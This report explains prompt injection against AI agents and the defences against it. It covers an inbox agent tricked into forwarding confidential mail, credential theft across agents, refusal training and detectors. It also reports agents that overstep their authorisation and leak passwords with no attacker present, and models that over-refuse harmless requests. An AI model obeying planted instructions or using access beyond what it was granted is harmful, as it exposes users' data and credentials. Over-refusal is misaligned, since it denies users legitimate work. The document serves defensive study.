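# Layered defences against prompt injection and data theft in AI agents: trained refusals, separate detectors, and the attacks that still get through

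## How planted instructions turn an agent against its user

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. Much of what it reads, such as web pages, incoming mail and files in public code repositories, comes from people its user does not know. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in this material to make the agent act for them. The aim is often exfiltration, which means sending private data, including passwords and access tokens, somewhere the user did not authorise.

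Developers train models not to follow planted instructions and add detectors, which are separate from the agent's own decision-making and inspect what it reads or is about to do. Neither defence stops every attack. Their combined protection depends on whether attacks that get past one also tend to get past the other, which is harder to measure than the performance of either alone.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. At first most people pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker outside the conversation places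 in data an application is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. Such an attacker needs no access to the victim's account, and one text on a public page can reach every agent that opens the page.

### The agent loop and the inbox

The software around the model runs a loop. It passes the user's request to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model outputs a final answer. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, this way and treats the loop as common to all agents. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and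 the prompt grows as the conversation does. A planted instruction that arrives early can therefore still be in the model's input many steps later, when the agent is doing something else.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's mail. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns nine ordinary messages and one that looks like a vendor's inquiry but also asks the agent to forward confidential mail to an outside address. An agent that resists the injection summarises the ten messages and may mention that one is odd. If the injection works, the agent calls the send function first, and the software runs that call with the user's own permissions. The user then receives the summary as expected.

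Versions of this case are common in explanations of prompt injection. Anthropic uses one to define the term in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's earlier article on browser agents, the planted instructions are in text that the user cannot see on the screen. *AI Security Lecture 4* (Popa, 2026), from a Berkeley security course, also gives the inbox agent a payment tool, so the attacker can try to steal money.

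A defence can act at three points in this attack. When the mail tool returns its ten messages, an input probe can inspect them before the model runs again. Training can make the model unlikely to respond to the planted request with a tool call. This learned tendency is called trained refusal, and it involves no outside check. If the model does output the call to forward mail, an action classifier can still block the call before the software runs it. Access rules also work at this last point. For an agent that only summarises mail, Popa's simplest remedy is to switch off every tool the job does not need, which removes the payment tool whatever the model outputs.

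### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by writing the database command first and passing the user's text separately as a parameter, which the database engine never runs as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that operation distinguishes the user's request from a stranger's email.

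Developers wrap each stretch of text in markers that give it a role, such as system instructions, user or tool result. Training is supposed to teach the model to follow instructions in the user role and to treat text in the tool role only as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 survey, describes these labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The model weighs a label along with the rest of the text, so a planted instruction can still override it.

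Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason inside models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was in force. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the marker's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average score of 85% as reasoning. The score was 83% when the researchers deleted all the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on the style of the writing, and the markers had almost no effect.

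Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and linked it to successful attacks, so the evidence doesn't rest on one conversation. They measured role confusion before the model had produced any output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents exfiltrate data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In the inbox case, then, the danger is an email that reads like something the user would write.

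*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) supports the same conclusion without involving an attacker. The study gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that could not all be followed, such as rival naming styles for the same field, and varied only where each instruction stood and how the prompt labelled it. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. The source of an instruction mattered less than the official ranking implies. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, run with its reasoning mode off, followed the user's instruction over one in a tool result only about 53% of the time. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

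Laddha and colleagues measured how weakly a model ranks its sources when nothing looks hostile, and how rarely it would tell the user that there had been a choice. Their figures are not attack success rates. A request to forward confidential mail looks far more suspicious than a request for a different naming style, and a model may have been trained specifically against it.

David C argues from the lack of a boundary that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can manipulate into using them. The argument seems sound as far as guarantees go, but he doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and that rate can fall a long way without reaching zero.

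### When an injection becomes a theft

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. The inbox agent meets all three with a single tool, because a mail account holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send messages.

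The outbound channel is the condition people most easily overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such a weakness between 2023 and 2025, and says that most of the fixes closed the route by which data left. The model could presumably still follow the planted instructions, but it could no longer send the data out by that route. Closing the channel also doesn't prevent harms that don't need one, such as deleted files.

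Untrusted content does not always come from criminals. As an anti-abuse measure, Alibaba Cloud had been using prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents. The Hacker News reported in December 2026 that the company would stop (*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*).

Credentials deserve separate treatment because a thief can use them as well as read them. A leaked access token lets the thief into whatever it unlocks, and it keeps working after the agent's session ends, until it expires or somebody revokes it. Even an ordinary inbox holds emails that work like credentials. Willison's example of an injected request targets password-reset emails, which can give an attacker access to accounts on other services.

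ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises research by the security firm Zenity Labs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies run agents. A single injection against one publicly accessible agent exposed that agent's temporary credentials. The platform's default permissions were so broad that those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, along with private conversations, source code and further stored credentials. The other agents' resistance to injection did not protect them, because the attacker could use the stolen credentials instead of injecting another prompt.

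### Two things called refusal

Developers use "refusal" for two behaviours. In the older, more familiar sense, a model declines a request from its own user, such as one for malware, mostly because the content is harmful. Here, it means that the model does not act on an instruction its user never gave. This kind of refusal depends on where the instruction came from, because forwarding a confidential email is fine if the user wants it forwarded.

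A model can get much better at resisting planted instructions without getting better at refusing harmful requests from its user. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports separate results for the two. On 61 malicious user requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each run ten times, Opus 5 refused 89.00% and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused 89.42%. On injection attacks in coding tasks, with extended reasoning on and no detectors, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% with Opus 4.8 to 0.56% with Opus 5. In this report, "trained refusal" therefore means only the refusal of planted instructions.

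### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Some agents leak credentials even when nobody has planted instructions. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Engineers call an agent overeager when it pursues the user's goal by means the user did not approve.

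Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an overeager action as one that the prompt doesn't authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. They tested agents on harmless tasks. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but it did in 17.1% of runs when they deleted only that passage. Product design also affected the rate. Three products with permissive defaults had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, depending on the model and product, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, stayed between 0.2% and 4.5%.

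An overeager agent may do the user the same damage as an injected one, but it has read no planted instruction for an input probe to detect or the model to refuse, so only a check on the outgoing action can help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the company tuned its action classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because internal testing had supplied real examples of those, and that the classifier blocks a dangerous action whatever prompted it. That is sensible engineering, but a score on overeager actions is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks injected ones. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also treats accidental damage and injection as separate safety problems, and worries more about injection.

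### The basic rates

Three rates describe most of the published results, and an invented test of the inbox agent can illustrate them. A tester builds ten scenarios, each with a different mailbox and attacker's goal, and makes ten attempts in each, so 100 messages carry planted instructions. Another 900 messages are harmless. Without a detector, the agent carries out the attacker's request in eight of the 100 attempts, spread across three scenarios. The tester then runs a detector over all 1,000 messages. It flags 90 of the 100 messages with planted instructions and nine of the 900 harmless ones.

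| Rate | How to count it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, per attempt | Successful attempts out of all attempts | 8 of 100, or 8% |
| Attack success rate, per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success out of all scenarios | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | Dangerous items the detector lets through out of all dangerous items | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False alarm rate (false-positive rate) | Harmless items the detector flags out of all harmless items | 9 of 900, or 1% |

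Attack success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per attempt or per scenario. The 0.56% for Opus 5 is the per-attempt rate in a test with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In the same test, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The lower figure is more relevant when an attacker gets only one try, and the higher when the attacker can keep trying.

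Attacks are rare in ordinary mail, so most alarms will be false even if the false alarm rate is only 1%. If ten messages in 100,000 carry planted instructions, the same detector will flag nine of them and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Popa's lecture uses "precision" for the share of alarms that are real and "recall" for the share of attacks the detector catches, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

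The miss rate also differs from the attack success rate, because the agent may have ignored some or all of the ten planted messages that the detector missed in the example. With both defences in place, an attack succeeds only when the detector misses the message and the agent obeys it. The eight messages that the agent obeyed might all be among the ten that the detector missed, or none of them might be. On these figures alone, the attack success rate with both defences could be anything from 0% to 8% per attempt.

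## Training the model to refuse injected instructions

Developers teach a model to refuse injected instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A typical example contains a user's request, material to work on, and an instruction planted in that material, along with either a correct answer to imitate or a rule for scoring the model's answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to answer the user's request and less likely to follow the planted instruction.

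A training example for the inbox agent might pair ten messages, one of which asks for confidential mail, with the summary the model would have written without that request. Most published methods aim to make the model carry on like this, as if the planted instruction were not there. They differ mainly in who writes the planted instructions and in how precisely training can identify the part of an answer that went wrong.

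### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes defending against prompt injection by ranking instructions by source. The application developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it isn't. The model should refuse outright only when it cannot continue otherwise.

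The researchers needed examples of lower-ranked instructions to follow as well as ones to ignore, because a model that saw only hostile instructions could learn to ignore everything below the top rank. For the first kind, they used a language model to split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They then placed the parts at different ranks and trained their model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions to ignore, they usually trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing them.

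The examples of indirect injection began as ordinary browsing tasks. A second model inserted instructions into the search results, but the target answer for the browsing model stayed the same. The researchers trained the second model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded it for confusing the browsing model.

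Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo with the ranking examples improved every main safety score compared with fine-tuning without them, by up to 63% for resisting attempts to extract the system message. Scores also rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a browser. Writing the ranking into the system message without extra training gave much less protection.

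Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, brought the method up to date for newer OpenAI models and stated the ranking as a procedure. Start with every possible response. Take the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest, and let each one narrow the set to the responses that satisfy it. If an instruction would leave nothing, skip it. In symbols, with C(i) for the responses that satisfy the i-th instruction and B(i) for those still allowed after it:

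B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if that leaves at least one response; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

This procedure would not protect the inbox if applied literally. "Summarise my mail" and "forward the confidential messages" don't contradict each other, so the agent would still follow the second instruction. The 2024 training data assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in a tool result. That is safer, but it nearly bans instructions from the lowest-ranked source, which is a problem when a user wants the agent to act on a document.

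The *IH-Challenge* tasks are deliberately easy except for the conflict between instructions. For example, a system message might forbid the model from revealing a PIN, while a lower-ranked message is designed to extract it. During training, an attacker model writes the lower-ranked message and tests its drafts against the current version of the defending model, so the attacks get harder as the defender improves. A short program checks each answer. Guo and colleagues preferred this to a language-model judge because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

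After GPT-5-Mini was trained this way, its score on OpenAI's internal set of agent injections rose from 0.44 to 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Then 127 paid testers attacked the original and retrained models on the *IH-Challenge* tasks, revising their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, or 1.5% and 0.4% of individual attempts. These tasks involved conflicts between messages of different rank, not hijacked mailboxes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, the retrained model remained vulnerable to people who could adapt their attacks, despite its perfect score on a fixed set.

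Other researchers are refining how instructions are ranked. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises violations near the top more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each instruction to produce the right and wrong answers, so no human or model has to write them.

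### Preferring one answer to another

A second line of work, centred on the University of California, Berkeley, simplifies the ranking to two kinds of text, a prompt to obey and data to process. In *StruQ* (2024), software in front of the model puts the two in separate channels, and fine-tuning teaches the model to take instructions only from the prompt channel. The trained models resisted a wide range of hand-written injections. They also resisted attacks optimised by an algorithm better than before, but not as well as they resisted the hand-written ones.

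*SecAlign* (2024) added an example of what not to do. Each training item has three parts: an input x that contains a planted instruction, a good answer that serves the user, and a bad answer that serves the attacker. Training compares the model's current probabilities with those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning:

margin = log [P_new(good | x) / P_old(good | x)] − log [P_new(bad | x) / P_old(bad | x)]

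loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The two copies are identical at first, so the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the model's preference for the good answer over the bad one grows beyond its starting level. This method is called direct preference optimisation, and it is a standard way to train models on pairs of answers.

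In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the *SecAlign* recipe to Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open-weight model. The share of tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel errands, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The original *SecAlign* results had suggested that the protection barely reduced performance.

*Meta-SecAlign* traces much of the damage to a shortcut the model learned. *SecAlign* put its simulated injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, the last instruction is the user's own request, which follows a long system message, and the model gave no answer to it. *Meta-SecAlign* therefore puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also has the model write its own good and bad answers before training, whereas *SecAlign*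 used answers from an older, weaker model.

With both changes, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. The training data contained only general instructions, such as a request for a recipe, and no agent tasks, so the model's learned refusals carried over to tool use. The training worked less well against stronger attacks, in which an algorithm used the model's internals to tune each injection. On a text benchmark, 47.1% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 98.1% with no defence.

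Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, identify a weakness in any method that scores an answer as a whole. A hijacked agent often does both jobs: it summarises the mail and also forwards it. That answer is neither the good example nor the bad one, and a single low score doesn't tell the model which half to change. Their method scores every token, using the original model as a teacher. The model in training answers the input with the planted instruction in it. The teacher reads the same input with the instruction removed and estimates how likely it would have been to produce each token of that answer:

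score of a token = log P_teacher(token | clean input) − log P_student(token | attacked input)

Tokens that belong to the summary are about as likely for the teacher as for the student, so they score near zero or higher. Tokens that begin a forwarding command are very unlikely for the teacher, whose input contains no request to forward anything, so they score far below zero.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They trained a new attacker model against each defended version and gave it ten tries per example. At least one try succeeded on 94.0% of examples with *Meta-SecAlign*, 61.2% with reinforcement learning that gave each answer one score, and 9.0% with *SecOPD*. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, *Meta-SecAlign* and *SecOPD* had similar rates of 5.5% and 4.7%, so that test alone would give a buyer little reason to choose one over the other.

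### Silence or a warning

A model that learns to behave as if the injection were absent also learns not to mention it, so the user gets a correct summary without learning that someone tried to steal their emails. Peng and colleagues note that their trained model's reasoning does not acknowledge the planted text, and that this may weaken detectors that look for signs of an attack in a model's reasoning.

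Anthropic says it instead trains Claude by reinforcement learning on simulated web content containing injections, and rewards the model when it correctly identifies the malicious instructions and declines to follow them. A model trained to identify attacks could also report them, but reports seem to be uncommon across the industry. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 19 models through 41,824 attack trajectories, found that explicit refusal was rare and that greater capability did not by itself make models more robust.

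### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

*StruQ*, *SecAlign* and *Meta-SecAlign* build their training injections from templates or by hand. A model can learn to resist those patterns and still follow other injections, so developers in both industry and academia now commonly pair training with an automated attacker that looks for injections the current model fails to resist, according to *PIPETTE* (2026). This search takes a lot of computing time. *SecPO* (2026) runs it throughout training and needed 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *RAISED* (2026) has the defended model write its own injections after it has solved each task.

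Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini and uses the results to harden the model. For its Workspace office products, Google combines this kind of testing with human testers who simulate attacks and a catalogue of newly discovered attack types. The model's own resistance is one layer of the defence in Workspace.

Anthropic has published attack success rates that show how well the training works with no detectors running. In its browser test, an attacker program had 100 attempts in each simulated environment and combined techniques that had worked before. Attempts succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. The rate for the older Sonnet 4 was also 13.8%, so a new generation did not by itself improve the result.

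More recent figures from Anthropic look worse because the tests changed. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) lists per-attempt success rates for browser injections without safeguards of 31.5% for that model, 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general release at the time. These rates can be compared with each other, but not with the earlier 8.0%. The kind of task matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reported from an earlier card that, also without safeguards, injections against Opus 4.6 never succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

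### OpenAI's retraining cycle

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company retrains the agent in Atlas, its web browser. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker model uses to revise its proposal. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker model an advantage. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent, prioritising attacks that the current one fails to resist, and releases it. OpenAI also gives the records to the teams that maintain monitoring and other safeguards.

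In one attack the cycle uncovered, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained on attacks like this one. OpenAI's post describes the method but gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much the update helped.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) trained an attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. In each round, the attacker could edit a single tool result or a few unprivileged files in the defender's task. It earned a reward if the defender carried out the attacker's goal, but nothing if it had edited anything a real outsider could not reach. The defender earned its reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The task requirement matters because a defender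 rewarded only for resistance could earn the full reward by doing nothing.

OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. To test GPT-Red as an attacker, the company rebuilt the scenarios of a public prompt injection contest. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter post on the same project, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6.

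OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. An August update gave separate results for attacks typed into the chat and attacks hidden in content that an agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on about 0.05% of the chat attacks. The average success rate for hidden attacks was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The hidden-attack rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads an inbox, and for Sol it is about 75 times the chat rate. Sol, the most capable of the three models, was also slightly the easiest to hijack, which fits the finding in *INFUSE*.

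Attacks succeeded even more often in harder tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and reserved the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding. The share of these reserved attacks that the model resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though some of the shortfall reflects errors in labelling and scoring. The model resisted all of the contest's human-written attacks. These figures are all for the same model and differ because of the choice of attacks.

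OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the training costs

An agent that ignores too much is of little use, so a low attack success rate should be reported with how many ordinary tasks the model still completes. AgentDojo measures both. The attack success rates below come from its fixed attacks, with no detectors, and the task completion figures come from runs with no attack. Chen and colleagues tested the Llama model, and Peng and colleagues tested the Qwen model.

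| Model and training | Attack success rate, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, *SecAlign* | 14.7% → 0% | 59.8% → 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, *Meta-SecAlign* | 14.7% → 1.9% | 59.8% → 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, *Meta-SecAlign* | 26.7% → 5.5% | 92.8% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reinforcement learning with one score per answer | 26.7% → 0.7% | 92.8% → 82.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, *SecOPD* | 26.7% → 4.7% | 92.8% → 90.7% |

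The 0% in the first row is the best security result in the table, but that model could barely function, and an agent that returns an empty answer can't carry out an injected instruction. The jump to 84.5% in the second row is peculiar to that Llama model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call before the training. Chen and colleagues could not fully explain why the training fixed this. In the Qwen rows, the method with the lowest attack success rate also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about ten percentage points.

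Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, increases when developers don't train against it. *IH-Challenge* includes harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out of training, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on sensitive topics fell from 0.773 to 0.613. The full training reduced performance less. The retrained model kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. For the 2024 instruction hierarchy, the losses were mostly on two sets of harmless prompts designed to look like attacks.

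Some side effects don't look like refusals. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the original Qwen model had solved and the *SecOPD* version had not. The reasoning was wrong in only four. In 20 cases, the model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

Documents that legitimately tell the agent what to do are the hardest case. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The user has authorised the agent to act on the notice, but not on any other instructions in the file. A model that learned to ignore all instructions in files could fail this task, but if it learned to follow them whenever a user points to a file, an attacker could easily use it to steal from the user. Over-refusal tests mostly put the harmless request in the user's own message, so they are weak evidence of how a model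 handles such documents. Chen and colleagues say their method assumes the surrounding software already identifies which text to trust, and that it gives no protection where the agent must decide this itself.

Training a model to refuse injected instructions can also make it better at handling documents. When asked to rephrase sentences worded as commands, without carrying them out, the original Llama model succeeded 19.8% of the time and the *Meta-SecAlign* version 78.9%. The same training would therefore help an assistant that edits instruction manuals.

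None of these scores measures how well a model resists malicious users, as the separate results for Claude Opus 5 showed. *SecAlign* does not defend against a user who tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. Resisting injected instructions and resisting malicious users can overlap when a developer writes the safety rules into the system message, because a forbidden request from the user then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. With such rules in place, the *IH-Challenge* training cut unsafe answers from 6.6% to 0.7%. A developer still has to test each skill separately.

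### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Fine-tuning uses examples to change how likely a model is to produce each answer. It can make the unwanted answer very rare for inputs that resemble the examples. Its effect on other inputs depends on how well the model generalises, and nobody can check every possible email. The model also still processes instructions and data as one stream.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, but an attacker can look for the easier ones. When Guo and colleagues froze their retrained model and let an attacker model learn to attack it, the attacker's success rate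 also started low and climbed.

OpenAI draws the same conclusion about its own browser. It compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, and considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims instead to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Anthropic likewise wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk, at a time when its best model, on its own, had a rate of 8.0%.

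Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They present their 9.0% as a challenge to the view that nobody can rely on the model itself for security, and the fall from 94.0% under the same type of attack strongly suggests that earlier training could have given much more protection. But they expect that future attacks may break their model, and recommend running it with input filters, limits on actions and as few permissions as the job allows.

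Willison (2026) reaches a similar position as an outside observer. An email agent built on Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing its secrets, withstood 6,000 attempts to extract one. He takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training is making attacks much harder. He would still not deploy an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out a later success.

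## Detectors that inspect what the agent reads

Even a well-trained model obeys some planted instructions, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model often cannot retrain it. The company can still add an input probe to check tool results before the agent acts on them. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) lists detection tools as one layer of its defence, alongside hardened system prompts and Spotlighting, which marks outside text as less trustworthy.

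An input probe can be a small classifier trained on labelled text, a general language model prompted to look for injections, or a classifier that reads the agent's internal activations. These designs differ in the information they can access and the delay they add.

### Small text classifiers

A text classifier is a small language model that outputs a score instead of more text. Software splits a tool result into tokens and runs the classifier on them to get a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text looks more like the injections in the training data, and the software flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Most of these classifiers receive only the text, so they cannot tell whether the user wanted the agent to act on, for example, a landlord's notice.

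Meta publishes Prompt Guard 2 as an open-source tool in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta trained the larger one on attacks in English and other languages. The smaller one stops slightly fewer attacks but suits developers who have little computing power and handle only English text. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, both versions split text into tokens in a modified way, which makes it harder to disguise an instruction by breaking up its words.

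Prompt Guard 2 processes up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. The software splits longer text into segments and keeps the highest score. Many other classifiers cut the text off at their limit, so they would never process an instruction near the end of a long email. These classifiers are small, which makes them fast. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) measured 0.19 seconds for Prompt Guard 2 on an ordinary processor in *BrowseSafe*.

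*InjecGuard* (2024) reports that some detectors had learned from their training data to treat certain words, such as "ignore", as sufficient evidence of an attack. Two leading detectors, the first version of Prompt Guard and one from the security company Protect AI, flagged a harmless sentence because it contained that word. The paper calls this fault over-defence. It introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure the fault and a classifier, now called PIGuard, trained to avoid it.

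Microsoft sells a detector of this kind, Prompt Shields, as part of its Foundry platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes it as a fine-tuned model that works in real time. It can scan user input and tool results, and it returns true-or-false values for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. The customer chooses whether to block flagged text or only annotate it.

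Microsoft suggests that customers with too many false alarms switch from blocking to annotating, or exempt trusted sources from the scan. But an annotated injection still reaches the agent, and an exemption for colleagues' email would also cover messages an attacker sends from a colleague's hijacked account.

### A language model as judge

Developers can also use a general language model as a judge, giving it the tool result and asking whether the result contains an injection. Popa suggests using a version of the agent's own model that is two or four times smaller. Developers often optimise the judge's prompt automatically on a set of examples. Unlike most small classifiers, a judge can easily take the user's request into account.

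Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built two judges from open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each received the user's request and up to 6,000 characters of one tool result. The prompt asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and required a one-word answer. Liu then used the model's probabilities for that word to calculate a score:

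score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

This score can be compared with a threshold, like a classifier's. Many commercial models don't provide suitable probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a company using one as a judge cannot easily tune it to a particular false alarm rate.

Judges are much slower than small classifiers. On full web pages, Zhang and colleagues measured about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 23 to 36 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. At 30 seconds each, checking 100 tool results one after another would take 50 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 also declined to judge 419 to 669 of the 3,680 test pages, depending on its settings, and the researchers counted these refusals as detections.

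A judge has to read the attacker's text, so an injection can target the judge as well as the agent. Popa, who makes this point about AI monitors in general, expects them to be somewhat more robust than the agents they watch because they focus on security and have no user task to complete.

### Reading the agent's activations

An activation probe is a simple classifier that uses numbers the agent's model has already computed while processing its input. OpenAI and Anthropic use activation classifiers to detect harmful requests. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested the same approach on eight open-weight models to see whether it could detect planted instructions.

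Their probe works at each step of the agent loop. The model processes the whole conversation, including the latest tool result. Before it generates its first output token, the software copies the activations, h, from one layer of the model at the point where the agent's turn begins. It then calculates:

z = w · h + b

p = σ(z)

Here w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the latest tool result contains an injection. Dong and colleagues fitted w and b to labelled examples. They labelled an example positive if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

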